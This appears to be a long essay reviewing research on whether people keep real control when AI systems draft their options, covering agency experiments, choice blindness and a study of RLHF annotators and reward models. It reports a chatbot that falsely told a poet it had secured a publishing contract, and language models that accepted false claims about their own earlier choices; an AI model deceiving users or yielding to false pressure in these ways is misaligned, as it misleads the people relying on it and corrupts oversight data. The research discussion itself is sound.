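The term "opting" comes from Ullmann-Margalit, who used it for the biggest personal decisions, at the other end of the scale from picking. In her account, people opt when they know that a decision will transform their beliefs and values and can't be reversed, and believe that they have a genuine choice. Afterwards, they keep measuring their actual life against the one they rejected. A note to her later essay *Big Decisions* (2006) describes a man who hesitated to have children because parenthood had made his friends boring. He eventually had a child, became boring and was happy. It's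 hard to say whether he chose well, because his preferences had changed since he made the choice.

She contrasts opting with converting and drifting. Converts feel compelled and see no other way. Drifters make a series of small decisions and realise only afterwards that together these set the course of their lives. Ji claims that an AI system can move people towards conversion or drift while they still seem to be opting. Suppose a system ranks ten careers for a school leaver and describes the first as realistic and a good fit. The school leaver applies for it without pressure from anyone. But she may never have asked what living that life would be like, which no ranking can tell her, and having ten options doesn't help if she sees them all in the system's terms.

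Ji's main example is a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. Over several months, a chatbot praised his work and then claimed to have negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It told him where to meet an agent, but the meeting never happened. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office in Hangzhou to ask for an explanation. A second example is a student who chooses computer science because AI makes the degree look valuable, even as AI makes junior programming jobs harder to get.

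Neither example fits the argument very well. The guard was misled by false statements that a human swindler could also have made. The student misjudged a changing labour market, which people also did before AI. Ji's stronger point is that a person with good advisers can treat an AI recommendation as one opinion among many, while someone without them may have little else to go on and less room for error. But the paper is a philosophical argument and doesn't measure how often any of this happens.

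Ullmann-Margalit's test for opting includes what people *believe* about their situation, so someone who wrongly thinks they have a genuine choice could still meet that part of it. Ji requires more, including the ability to understand, question and revise the future on offer. This requirement seems reasonable, but many decisions people made without AI would fail it too. Ji accepts that families, teachers and markets have always shaped what people aspire to, but argues that AI turns these slow, varied influences into one quick path.

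The idea doesn't apply directly to the bus plan, since Ullmann-Margalit excludes decisions that people make in an official role. For personal decisions, she describes a sensible way to avoid an irreversible leap by breaking it into smaller steps. Someone offered a university post abroad could first teach there for a term. An AI system could easily suggest this. But people also drift by taking small steps, so it matters whether they know where the steps lead and can still turn back.

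### When the option-maker has less power

Rosenthal himself later wrote in *The Setter Model* (2012) that the model puts "enormous, restrictive structure on the political process". The most important restriction is that only the setter can make proposals, but users of AI systems can often get around it.

Suppose the official can write her own plan for four buses an hour, which is her ideal, but the work would be as bad for her as being 1.5 buses away from it. She will then refuse anything above 5.5. The company can no longer get her to accept seven, but it can still get more than she wants. In this example, the company's power is limited by how much work it takes her to write an alternative, and it would have almost no power if she could add one in five minutes.

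Rival proposers can have a similar effect. If two companies compete for the contract and each would rather run a few buses than none, each has a reason to undercut the other until one offers four. Romer and Rosenthal similarly describe the usual theory of elections, in which competition drives both candidates towards what the median voter wants. They left open whether weaker competition would bring the same result or leave the setter some of its monopoly power. A user who asks a second AI system for options may not get a real rival to the first if both learned from similar material and were given the same narrow brief.

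Another reply is that an option-maker who shares the chooser's aims does no harm. If the bus company also wanted four buses, it would show her a plan with four. Bachrach and Baratz go further and say that power requires a conflict of interests or values. They imagine an armed sentry who orders a man in uniform to halt. If the man stops because he is a soldier who believes in obeying sentries, the gun makes no difference, and the sentry has not exercised power over him.

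A record of constant approval could even mean that the official is influencing the AI system. Bachrach and Baratz note that a president who sends Congress only the bills it is likely to pass doesn't have power over Congress just because they all become law. Similarly, Aghion and Tirole note that subordinates may not propose what they expect a manager to turn down, so counting how often the manager overrules them can understate the manager's influence. If the AI system has learned to draft only what the official would accept, she may be shaping its plans without noticing.

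Shared aims remove the harm, but she may still lack effective control. If the system shows her a plan with four buses because she wants four, and would have shown five had she wanted five, her judgement determines the result. If it would have shown four whatever she wanted, she got the plan she wanted only by luck.

### Steering without aims

Many AI systems have no stake in the outcome. *Intelligent AI Delegation* says that most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda, though they may still behave in undesirable ways. The setter model might therefore seem to apply only when someone with a stake, like the bus company, is behind the system.

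But the official can get the same menu without such a company. Suppose an engineer has copied a standard from the city's busiest routes into the system, which says that buses should never be more than nine minutes apart. The system drafts plans in steps of half a bus an hour, up to the eight an hour that the road can take, and drops those that break the rule. At 6.5 buses an hour the gap is just over nine minutes, and at seven it is about eight and a half. The official therefore sees 7, 7.5 and 8, and picks 7, the same plan she would have picked from the greedy company's menu.

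Every filter needs some rule of this kind, and the rule will tend to use what is easy to specify. *Behavioural feasible set* points out that prudence, fairness and safety margins are hard to measure and to write into a contract. They are also hard to write into an instruction to an AI system. The summer closure could have disappeared just as innocently, for example if the official's request mentioned an eight-week closure and the system took the dates as fixed. Even without dropping a plan, a system can influence the choice through the order of the options and which one is the default.

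It would be odd to say that the engineer's rule has power over the official, because it has no interests that conflict with hers and can't threaten her. Debnam (1975), in *Nondecisions and Power*, made a similar objection to Bachrach and Baratz, arguing that the idea of a nondecision fails to separate covert control from a general bias in how a system works. The distinction matters a great deal for blame, since the company set out to exploit her and the engineer didn't, but it doesn't change the number of buses.

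An accidental filter may also be harder to discover. The official might distrust a bus company's software and look for what it had left out, but she has less reason to distrust a system that nobody is trying to profit from. Asking the system for more options will hardly help if the same rule filters those too. If it drafted plans in steps of a quarter of a bus, for example, she would also see 6.75, 7.25 and 7.75, but still nothing close to four. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) argues that approval is substantive only if the person can inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and really override the recommendation. Here, that evidence includes the nine-minute rule, which doesn't appear in any of the three plans.

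## Whether feeling in control is evidence of control

The official who picks seven buses an hour from the options 7, 7.5 and 8 will probably feel that she made the decision. That feeling is good evidence of control only if people have it more often, or more strongly, when they are in control than when they aren't. Psychologists have tested this by secretly taking control away from people, or by leaving their control unchanged and altering something else, and then asking how much control they felt.

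### Where the feeling comes from

The comparator model, an influential account of the feeling of control, began as a theory of how the brain controls movement. When someone moves her hand, her brain sends a command to the muscles and predicts what she will see and feel. If the prediction matches what happens, she experiences the movement and its effects as her own. If it doesn't, something else seems to be responsible. Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard (2014) review the evidence for this in *From action intentions to action effects*. In a typical experiment, people move a joystick while watching a virtual hand on a screen. If the researchers make the virtual hand move at a slightly different angle, people more readily attribute its movement to someone else, and delays have a similar effect.

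The model explains why people stop feeling in control better than it explains why they feel in control in the first place. A perfect match produces no error signal, and it isn't obvious how the absence of a signal could make anyone feel in control. Perhaps people assume they are in control until something goes wrong.

Wegner and Wheatley, in *Apparent Mental Causation* (1999), argue that people infer their own agency much as they infer that one billiard ball has moved another. People feel that they caused an action when the thought of it comes shortly before it (priority), the thought fits the action (consistency), and no other cause is visible (exclusivity). If, on a windless day, you thought that a certain tree branch was about to move and then it did, and this kept happening, you would start to feel that you were moving the branch. You wouldn't feel this if the branch had moved before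 you thought of it, if something else had moved instead, or if you had noticed a lumberjack pulling it. On this account the feeling can easily be wrong, because an unconscious process could produce both the thought and the action.

Other researchers think the feeling of control comes from several cues, including signals from a person's own movements, how easily they selected the action, what happened next and who else was present, and that the most reliable cues count most. *Modulating the sense of agency with external cues* (Moore, Wegner and Haggard, 2009) found some support for this. Showing people the effect of a movement in advance changed how closely they connected the movement with the effect, most of all when the movement was involuntary and they had no motor command of their own to go by.

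Some cues affect felt control more than others. *Investigating the Prospective Sense of Agency* (2017) found that the ease of selecting an action had a small but reliable effect, while showing people something other than what they had done had a larger one. A 2013 experiment, described in a review by Chambon, Sidarus and Haggard, varied how hard an action was to select and whether its result was expected. Felt control fell sharply only when selection was harder and the result was unexpected, which suggests that people don't easily give up the assumption that they are in control.

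### A cursor that somebody else stopped

To test their theory, Wegner and Wheatley had 51 students share a computer mouse with a partner who seemed to be another student but was working for the researchers. The two rested their fingers on a small board attached to the mouse and moved a cursor slowly around a picture of about 50 toys, stopping every 30 seconds or so. After each stop, the student marked a point on a line that ran from "I allowed the stop to happen" to "I intended to make the stop", which the researchers converted to a percentage. The students also heard words through headphones, supposedly as a distraction.

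On four of the trials, the partner had secret instructions to stop the cursor on a particular toy, such as a swan. The student heard the toy's name 30 seconds, five seconds or one second before the stop, or one second after it. Students rated these forced stops as 52% intended on average. Their ratings were higher when the word came one or five seconds before the stop than when it came 30 seconds before or one second after, as the priority condition predicts.

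Hearing a toy's name alone did not draw students to it. When the partner let them decide when to stop, they stopped on average 7.6 cm from a toy they had just heard named and 7.8 cm from one they had not, a difference that was not statistically significant.

The ratings of these free stops matter more for the official's case. Students rated them as 56% intended, only four points above the stops somebody else had forced, so a rating was very little help in working out who had stopped the cursor.

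The evidence about timing is weaker. The partner often failed to force the stop, so each of the four timings had only 27 to 40 usable ratings, and only eight students had usable ratings for all four. Many students also said they had looked for the toy they heard named, so a stop on it may have felt like the end of their own search. Philosophers have objected that the students had their hands on the board and may have felt that they had contributed to a joint movement, not that their thoughts had caused it. This would explain why the ratings are near the middle of the scale, but the ratings would still distinguish free stops from forced ones just as poorly.

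Later studies found similar illusions with different tasks. In *Everyday Magical Powers* (2006), Pronin, Wegner and colleagues had people put a voodoo hex on someone. Those who had first been led to think ill of the victim were more likely to believe they had done harm. Spectators who had thought positively about a basketball player's shots were also more likely to think they had helped him score. Linser and Goschke (2007) found that images people could not consciously see led them to overestimate their control over events they could not influence. None of these studies repeats the mouse experiment, so they support the theory but don't show how large the original effect is.

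### When selecting is easy

*From action intentions to action effects* describes an experiment in which Wenke, Fleming and Haggard (2010) changed how much control people felt without changing how much they had. People saw an arrow and pressed the left or right key to match it, and then a coloured patch appeared. Just before the arrow, the researchers flashed another arrow, too briefly for anyone to notice, that pointed either the same way or the opposite way. When the hidden arrow pointed the same way, people responded faster and felt more control over the colours that followed, even though the colours depended on their key presses to the same degree in both conditions.

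Chambon and Haggard (2012), in *Sense of control depends on fluency of action selection, not motor performance*, tested whether people feel in control because they notice that they are responding quickly. They changed the timing so that a matching hidden arrow slowed people down and caused more errors. People still felt more control after matching arrows. Chambon and Haggard concluded that the feeling depends on how smoothly the brain selects an action before carrying it out. In a later experiment, magnetic pulses delivered at the moment of selection to a region at the side of the brain removed the difference in felt control without affecting response times.

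Chambon and Haggard added a neutral hidden arrow, which pointed both ways. People felt less in control after opposing arrows than after neutral ones, but no more in control after matching arrows. This fits the idea that people feel in control by default and that difficulty reduces the feeling, rather than ease increasing it.

In everyday life, choosing easily is often a reasonable sign of control. A good tennis player who selects a backhand without hesitation usually knows where the ball will land, because both the ease and the accuracy come from practice. With AI-generated options, ease may no longer indicate control. If an AI system's summary of a bus plan is clear and answers every obvious objection, an official can select the plan without hesitation even if she knows almost nothing about buses. Her ease then comes from the system's writing rather than her own experience.

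This parallel has a limit, because the hidden arrows had their effect only while they stayed hidden. Damen, van Baaren and Dijksterhuis (2014), in *You should read this!*, showed people the word "left" or "right" and let them press either key. When the word was too brief to see, people felt less agency if they pressed the other key than if they followed the word. When they could read it, they felt less agency if they followed it, presumably because they noticed that the word, rather than their own intention, might explain what they did.

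If the same is true of written options, an official who follows a clearly labelled recommendation will feel less like the author of the decision than one whom the system steered to the same plan through wording or order. People would then feel most in charge when the influence on them was best hidden. An experiment with two words and two keys is too little evidence to be confident of this, but the prediction is easy to test. Researchers could give everyone the same three plans, worded and ordered to favour the same one, and label it as the recommendation for only half the participants.

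### A free choice with a fixed result

Magicians use methods called forces to make a spectator end up with a particular card. In one, called equivoque or the magician's choice, the magician puts two cards on the table and asks the spectator to point to one. Suppose he wants her to have the card on the left. If she points to it, he says it is hers. If she points to the other card, he says they will put that one aside, which leaves her with the card on the left. The trick works because he doesn't explain in advance what pointing will mean. Psychologists Pailhès and Kuhn studied forcing, including equivoque, and found that people felt free although the outcome was fixed.

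The spectator's feeling of control is partly correct. Nobody influenced which card she pointed to, so she controlled that completely. But she wrongly concludes that she also controlled which card she got. The official makes the same mistake when she carefully compares three plans after the finance office has already paid for the shuttles.

An AI system could produce a similar result in conversation, even if nobody intended it. Suppose it asks the official which plan she would like to discuss. If she says B, it treats her answer as a preference and starts working out the details. If she says C, it treats her answer as a concern about B, explains why the ferry would be unreliable and returns to the shuttles. She would feel that she had directed the conversation, and in a sense she would have, but both answers lead to B. To discover this, she would have to repeat the conversation and give the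 other answer, which people rarely do after making a decision.

### Timing an action and its effect

When people are asked how much control they felt, they may say what seems reasonable without consulting any feeling. Many researchers therefore use an indirect measure called intentional binding. When people cause a tone by pressing a key, they tend to perceive the press as slightly later than it was and the tone as slightly earlier, so the two events seem closer together than they were.

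In the original method, people watch a fast-moving clock hand and report where it was when they pressed the key or heard the tone. The researchers compare these reports with those from trials that have only a press or only a tone. Suppose a tone follows a press by 250 milliseconds, and someone perceives the press 20 milliseconds late and the tone 50 milliseconds early. The interval then seems to last 180 milliseconds, so the binding is 70 milliseconds. A simpler method is to ask people to estimate the interval directly. Researchers took binding as a sign of intention because it disappears when something else moves the person's finger.

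Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used this measure in a flight simulator. Thirteen people from the French aerospace laboratory, none of them expert at controlling an aircraft, followed a flight path and changed heading when another aircraft got in the way. At the lowest level of automation, they chose a new heading, entered it with a scroll wheel and pressed a button to apply it. At the second level, the system chose the heading and they did the rest. At the third, the system also entered the heading and they only pressed the button. At the highest, they only watched.

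After each manoeuvre, participants estimated the time between the button press and a message that showed whether the conflict was resolved. The real delay was 0.75, 1.5 or 2.25 seconds. After every nine trials, they also rated how strongly they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, their estimates grew longer and their ratings fell. Within each person, longer estimates were closely associated with lower ratings, with an average correlation of −0.84, although each correlation used only four points. At the shortest delay, automation had no significant effect on the estimates.

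The third level is very close to the official's situation, since the system made the decision and the person approved it. The button press was the same as at the lowest level and only the steps before it had changed, yet people felt less responsible for the manoeuvre. This is encouraging because it suggests that someone who merely approves a proposal can feel the difference between approving and deciding.

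However, participants knew whether they or the automation had chosen the heading, whereas the students with the mouse did not know who had stopped the cursor. The person's work and control also decreased together, so either could explain the result. When people use AI, one can decrease without the other. An official who spent a month writing the criteria may have a great deal of control even though she has almost nothing to do on the day she signs.

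Another experiment suggests that people can feel more in control when a machine overrules them. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (Pagliari, Chambon and Berberian, 2022) describes a game in which people moved a dot on a screen. The controls responded with a delay, which made the game very hard. Players felt more in control when the computer ignored their wrong commands than when it carried out every command.

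Whether this was an illusion depends on what the players wanted to control. They could more easily get the dot where they wanted it, so in that sense their control may have increased. But if a player had wanted to move the dot somewhere else, the computer would have ignored her input. Her feeling of control reflected how well she was doing at the assigned goal, so she couldn't tell from it that other goals were now out of reach. An official whose system filters out "bad" plans may be in the same position.

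Researchers also dispute what binding measures. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (Woolford and Suzuki, 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which people passively watched a virtual copy of their own arm press a key, and the interval seemed just as compressed as when they pressed it themselves. Other studies found more binding when the first event was more likely to have caused the second, whether or not anyone intended it. A short perceived interval may therefore reflect the perception that one event caused another more than the feeling of having caused it oneself.

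Woolford and Suzuki had people press a virtual button using a robotic arm that let them feel the button's resistance. A tone followed 300, 500 or 700 milliseconds later. People worked alone, with a computer or with another person, and in the shared conditions both partners moved the same cursor. The type of partner made no overall difference to binding. Among human pairs, people who reported more agency also showed more binding, but this pattern did not appear when the partner was a computer. Woolford and Suzuki conclude that binding mainly reflects how well people can predict the sensory effects of their movements. That makes it a doubtful measure of who made a decision, especially when people work with machines.

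### When people have reasons

The experiments described so far required little thought. Yavuz, Bonicalzi and colleagues (2025), in *Rational choices elicit stronger sense of agency in brain and behavior*, came closer to real decisions by comparing picking with choosing. On each of 240 trials, 53 people selected one of two coloured balls. Each colour was worth one to four points, which people learned as they played. Whichever ball they selected, they had a 50% chance of getting its points and otherwise got nothing. They then rated their control over the outcome.

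People reported about nine points more control, on a scale of 100, when the balls had different colours than when they were identical. They had a reason to prefer one ball only when the balls differed. This feeling of greater control was partly accurate, because choosing a four-point ball over a one-point ball raised the points they could expect on average from half a point to two, while choosing between identical balls made no difference. But they had no influence over whether they won, and everyone received the same cash bonus at the end.

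People also gave higher ratings when they won with the better ball than when they won with the worse one, partly because of the size of the prize. The difference disappeared among two-point wins, and among three-point wins it was three points on the rating scale. People generally report more control when things turn out well. If plan B succeeds, the official may later feel more strongly that it was her decision, although the success cannot change how she made it.

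The experiment also included something like the 17 missing drafts. On some trials, people saw a black box above their two balls and knew that it might contain others they could not select. They rated their control before they found out what was inside. Even with the box in view, their ratings fell by only about one point in 100, though people varied a great deal. The official has no black box on her screen, so she has even less to prompt her to wonder about the summer closure.

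### From key presses to written options

Choosing a bus plan takes longer than most of these tasks, involves more to understand and produces results later. If the buses start running three weeks after the official signs, she can't estimate the delay in milliseconds. Felt authorship is also partly a belief, which she can think about and revise, while the sense of agency over a key press lasts only a moment.

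Most of the evidence also concerns movements and their effects, not the decision-level agency that Kong describes. The preprint *Reconceptualising the sense of agency* treats deciding as a mental action in which a person selects, commits to, revises or withholds an intention. It argues that generative AI acts mainly at this level, before any movement begins. It proposes ways to test this but reports no data.

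The comparator model suggests that the official's feeling of control gives her almost no protection against a biased menu, because the feeling depends on whether her action has the effect she predicted. She clicks on seven buses an hour and the screen confirms seven buses an hour. Her prediction is met whether the menu came from a fair search, the greedy bus company or the engineer's nine-minute rule.

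A menu can easily satisfy Wegner and Wheatley's conditions for feeling that one has caused an action. When the system describes a plan to a user shortly before she selects it, her thought of the plan precedes the action and fits it. She might notice the system's influence only if the third condition fails, which requires that the action have no other apparent cause. She is more likely to see the system as a rival cause if it openly recommends the plan than if it merely leaves out the alternatives.

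The same theory explains how someone could have control without feeling it. Wegner and Wheatley think that a thought produces the feeling of will only if it occurs just before the action, perhaps within a few seconds and at most about 30 seconds. They expect a plan made long beforehand to contribute little to that feeling unless the person recalls it as she acts. That could be why the official who wrote the criteria told her colleague that the computer chose.

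Pagliari and colleagues report an experiment in which people felt the most agency when they had the most alternatives and the least when they had only one. If this applies to menus, the official will feel more in control when the bus company shows her 7, 7.5 and 8 than when it shows her only 7, even if she ends up with seven buses both times. The longer menu does give her a little effective control, since she could have chosen eight, but it brings her no closer to the four she wanted.

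When people feel in control by default, the feeling is only weak evidence of real control, though its absence is more informative. To take invented figures, suppose that people have real control in half of their decisions with AI, and that they feel in control in 90% of those cases and in 75% of the rest. If someone feels in control of a decision, the chance that she is rises only from 50% to about 55%. If she doesn't, it falls to about 29%.

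Product design could weaken the evidence further. Pagliari and colleagues report that people accept automated systems less readily when they feel less in control of them, so a company has a commercial reason to increase the feeling of control whether or not it increases actual control. There can also be a safety reason, because operators who feel uninvolved are slower to notice faults and take over. Pagliari and colleagues acknowledge that an illusion of control might keep operators engaged, although they say that creating one raises obvious ethical questions. If designers adjust a system until its users feel in charge, that feeling is better evidence of the designers' success than of who makes the decisions.

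Unlike arrows and tones, written options give people reasons. The official can ask herself why she preferred plan B, and whether she would have thought of the hospital if the summary hadn't mentioned it. Her answers could be a better guide than the feeling of control, provided she knows what her reasons were. Experiments on choice blindness suggest that people sometimes don't know their reasons, since they often defend an option without noticing that it isn't the one they chose.

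## Whether people notice when a choice is not their own

If a colleague asks the transport official why she signed plan B, she may say that the footbridge is close to the hospital. She would mean it but could be wrong about why she chose the plan. Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued in *Telling More Than We Can Know* that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their choices and explain those choices much as an outsider would.

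In one study, interviewers who claimed to be running a consumer survey asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one, yet nobody mentioned position when giving reasons. When the interviewers asked directly whether position might have mattered, nearly everyone said no. Since the stockings were identical, people had no basis for preferring one pair and could only pick, in Ullmann-Margalit's sense. But the interviewers had asked about quality, so people found reasons. Psychologists call it confabulation when people sincerely explain a choice with reasons that did not cause it.

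Nisbett and Wilson think people build such explanations from general ideas about what usually causes a choice or a reaction. In another study, 152 students read a passage from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some versions left out a description of the baby's messy crib. Leaving it out made no detectable difference to how strongly the passage affected readers, but 86% of those who read the description said it added to the effect. Students whose version lacked it predicted almost exactly the same influence, so those who read it judged its effect no better than people who were guessing.

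On this theory, people's explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. The official may not see Plan B's place in the list as a plausible cause.

Nisbett and Wilson admit that they looked for situations in which they expected people to be wrong. Later research is more favourable to self-knowledge. *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (2025), by Morris, Carlson and colleagues, reports five studies in which people chose between options with several attributes, such as homes to rent, and then reported how they had chosen. The researchers compared these reports with the process that best explained each person's choices. People described their own choices more accurately than informed observers did. If the official has costs and journey times in front of her, she may know quite well how she weighed them.

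*Telling Just What We Know* (2025) objects on philosophical grounds that the usual reading of the stockings study confuses a decision process with its causes. Someone might know that she compared the four pairs and settled on the last one without knowing why it appealed to her. This is a fair defence of introspection, but the official also needs to know the causes to find out whether the menu steered her.

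### Choosing one face and explaining another

The stockings study shows that position influenced the group's choices, but does not show which individuals it influenced. In *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) found a way to identify individuals who gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

The experimenter held up two photographs of women's faces and asked the participant to point to the more attractive one. A card hidden behind each photograph showed the other face. The experimenter laid the photographs face down and slid the hidden card across the table, covering the original with his sleeve. The photograph was out of sight for about two seconds. The participant picked up the card, saw the face she had just rejected, and explained why she had chosen it.

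In one experiment, 120 people each chose the face they preferred from 15 pairs, and the experimenter secretly swapped three of their choices for the faces they had rejected. Two people saw how the trick worked because the experimenter performed it badly, and excluding them left 354 swaps. People noticed 46 of these (13%) at the time, and no more than 26% counting every later claim of detection. Some people had two or five seconds to look at each pair, and others had as long as they liked. Even with unlimited time and dissimilar faces, people noticed no more than 27% of the swaps at the time.

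Johansson and colleagues named this failure choice blindness. Raters who did not know which explanations followed a swap found them no different from the others in detail, emotion or confidence. Some people praised a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had chosen a blonde. Others said they liked a smile while holding a picture of a solemn woman, so they were still describing their original choice. Of the people who noticed nothing, 84% believed they would notice such a trick.

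### From faces to moral and political opinions

People may have little reason to remember which of two strangers they found more attractive. In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) tried the method on moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 statements from 1 to 9. Some statements were general principles and others concerned current disputes, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor e-mail to fight crime and terrorism. When people turned back to the first page to discuss their answers, a strip of paper had stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing reversed versions of some statements. Someone who had strongly agreed that the government should forbid surveillance now seemed to have strongly agreed that it should permit it.

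Of the participants, 69% accepted at least one of two reversals, and 53% argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original view at least once. They noticed a reversal more often when they had expressed a strong opinion, but they still missed 31% of reversals when their answer had been at the very end of the scale.

Other researchers have found very different rates of noticing. *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* compared neutral faces with sad ones. Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013) altered people's replies to a political survey during a Swedish general election, in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*. *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* found that warnings helped people notice swaps sooner, but not more often.

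| What the researchers swapped or reversed | Source | Share that people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | Johansson and colleagues | 13% at once, at most 26% in all |
| Neutral faces | *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | 34% in all |
| Sad faces | *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness* | 18% in all |
| Moral principles | Hall and colleagues | 34% at once, 44% in all |
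| Views on current moral issues | Hall and colleagues | 49% at once, 50% in all |
| Replies to a political survey | Hall and colleagues | At most 22% |
| Identification decisions | *Warnings to Counter Choice Blindness for Identification Decisions* | 19% at once, 61% in all |

For identification decisions, the rate at which people notice a swap more than triples when it includes what they said later. *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports a similar gap among 11- to 16-year-olds, who noticed about 10% of swaps at the time and more than half in retrospect. Either people worked out afterwards that their choice had been swapped, or many had noticed and kept quiet.

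### When people keep the view they defended

Accepting a swapped answer can change what people later prefer. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014), in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, describe earlier studies in which people liked the rejected option more within seconds of being given it as their choice. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, found a longer-lasting effect in two experiments, the first with 140 people. In *Lasting Political Attitude Change Induced by False Feedback About Own Survey Responses*, the change persisted about a week later. It was greatest among people who had been free to explain the false answer at length, which suggests that their own explanations partly persuaded them.

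It is less clear whether such changes affect how people vote. The Swedish researchers found that altered survey replies shifted voting intentions, but *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, a study in Argentina, found no shift. *Depolarizing American voters* reports that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to rival candidates, "at least, momentarily".

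If the effect is real, asking the official a week later whether she still agrees with plan B is a poor way to tell whether she chose it for her own reasons. She may agree partly because she has spent the week defending it.

### Fifty people comparing AI responses

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) studied choice blindness in a task that AI companies rely on. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people called annotators read two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one. Developers use many thousands of these marks to train a second model, the reward model, which scores responses. They then adjust the AI system to produce responses that score higher, so the annotators' choices affect how it answers other users.

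Wu asked 50 people online to compare 20 pairs of responses each. After ten of the choices, Wu showed them a response on a new page, described it as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify it. In four of those ten cases, it was actually the response they had rejected. People objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 people objected to none.

One person chose a response that used the planet Venus to explain why people call Lucifer the morning star. The page then showed the other response, which claimed that Lucifer was itself a planet, and the person praised that response as specific and accurate.

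That case is striking but not typical. Wu had language models sort the justifications by the response each one described, then checked the results by hand.

| Type of justification | Number of swaps | What the person wrote about |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | 18 | The mistake itself |
| Recall | 69 | The response they had originally chosen |
| Accepted | 42 | The response they had rejected |
| Generic | 71 | Nothing specific to either response |

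Only the 42 accepted swaps, or 21% of the total, are clear cases of confabulation. In the 69 recall cases, people gave reasons that fitted their real choice, so they may have known what they had chosen and just not reread the text on the page. The generic answers, such as "Good response. I like it", could come from people who were confabulating, remembering or hurrying to finish.

Overall, 40% of participants showed some sign of awareness, and nine people who had objected to none of their swaps described the manipulation in a questionnaire afterwards. Wu argues that this makes no difference to AI training, because an annotator who notices an error and says nothing leaves the same bad data as one who doesn't notice.

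But the swaps in this experiment came after people had made their selections. Ordinary annotation usually records the selection without asking for a justification, so it would have recorded what people really chose, and the 91% is not an estimate of how many training labels are wrong. It does suggest that annotators would rarely catch a fault that attributed the wrong choice to them. Wu cites one such fault in UltraFeedback, a widely used dataset, where correcting a scoring bug changed the preferred response in nearly half of the examples. People found the bug only by inspecting the data by hand, months after the dataset's release.

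### What wrong labels do to a reward model

To see how much wrong labels matter, Wu trained reward models on about 160,000 comparisons after deliberately reversing some of them. The models use a standard formula in which the chance that people prefer response A to response B depends on the difference between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula gives a 73% chance that people prefer A. If the gap shrinks to half a point, the chance falls to 62%, but A still ranks first. A test that counts only how often the model ranks the right response first can therefore miss a large loss of information.

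Wu found that reversing about 16% of the labels halved the average gap in a small model, and reversing about 33% did so in a larger one. Yet reversing 10% of the labels reduced the small model's ranking accuracy by only 0.9 percentage points, and reversing 30% reduced it by 4.5. The effect also depended on which labels were reversed. When Wu reversed the 30% of comparisons with the smallest score gaps, the small model ranked 40% of test pairs differently from a model trained on unaltered labels. Reversing the 30% with the largest gaps changed the ranking of only 23%. Annotators are also likely to have the weakest preferences in close comparisons.

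Wu then used the reward models to choose the best of up to 64 responses to each of 200 prompts, and judged the results with the unaltered model. With half the labels reversed, the chosen responses were no better than random ones, as expected, since labels that are wrong half the time carry no information. The damaged model's scores still rose as it had more responses to choose from. This would happen with any scoring rule, because the highest of 64 scores is usually higher than the highest of two. A developer who watched only those scores would think the selection was working.

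Replacing the annotators with language models would not remove the problem. Wu tested 15 models by calmly telling each one that it had preferred the response it had rejected. Nine accepted this false claim at most 1.5% of the time, but the others did so 4% to 33% of the time. The models could reread their earlier answers. When Wu had them choose without giving reasons, DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5% to 52%. Most models also gave in when Wu correctly stated their choice but urged them to reconsider, with a median rate of 91%. The models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may do better.

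### People who noticed and said nothing

In choice blindness experiments, researchers usually count the swaps people report, but people may notice a swap without reporting it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, looked for unreported detection in two computer experiments with 64 people. Each person chose between 30 pairs of images, and the computer swapped eight of the choices. Afterwards, the researchers told people about the swaps, showed them all the pairs and asked them to identify which had been swapped.

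With colour photographs, people reported 56% of the swaps at the time, and the total rose to 92% when swaps they identified later were included. With black-and-white faces, it rose only from 60% to 72%. Grassi and colleagues judged that people had noticed, without saying so, 83% of the unreported swaps of photographs and 29% of the unreported swaps of faces, or about 66% of all unreported swaps.

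People's pupils, which widen with surprise, also widened after swaps, whether or not people reported them. But pupils can widen without the person being aware of anything wrong, and an earlier study had attributed the same response to mental effort. The memory test is better evidence, although people could have used it to work out afterwards that there had been a swap. For example, someone might see a pair again, know which photograph she liked and remember explaining why she chose the other. This may be why the rates were so much lower for faces, which are harder to remember.

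Many people who kept quiet about a swap thought they had pressed the wrong key. Of the ten people in the first experiment who never objected, nine said they thought the wrong images were part of the task, and eight said they had made up reasons for the image on the screen. One participant was openly surprised by the first two swaps but explained the choices anyway. These people were playing along, so they were not confabulating in the strict sense, which requires sincerity.

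Politeness could also keep people from objecting, especially when that means telling an experimenter he has made a mistake or cheated. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's research digest that interviews after the original experiment had ruled this out. People's surprise when they learned of the trick supports him. So does the moral survey, where anyone could avoid embarrassment by saying they had ticked the wrong box. Wu's participants worked online, with no experimenter present to embarrass, and still reported few swaps. But they were paid by the task, so they had little reason to stop and complain.

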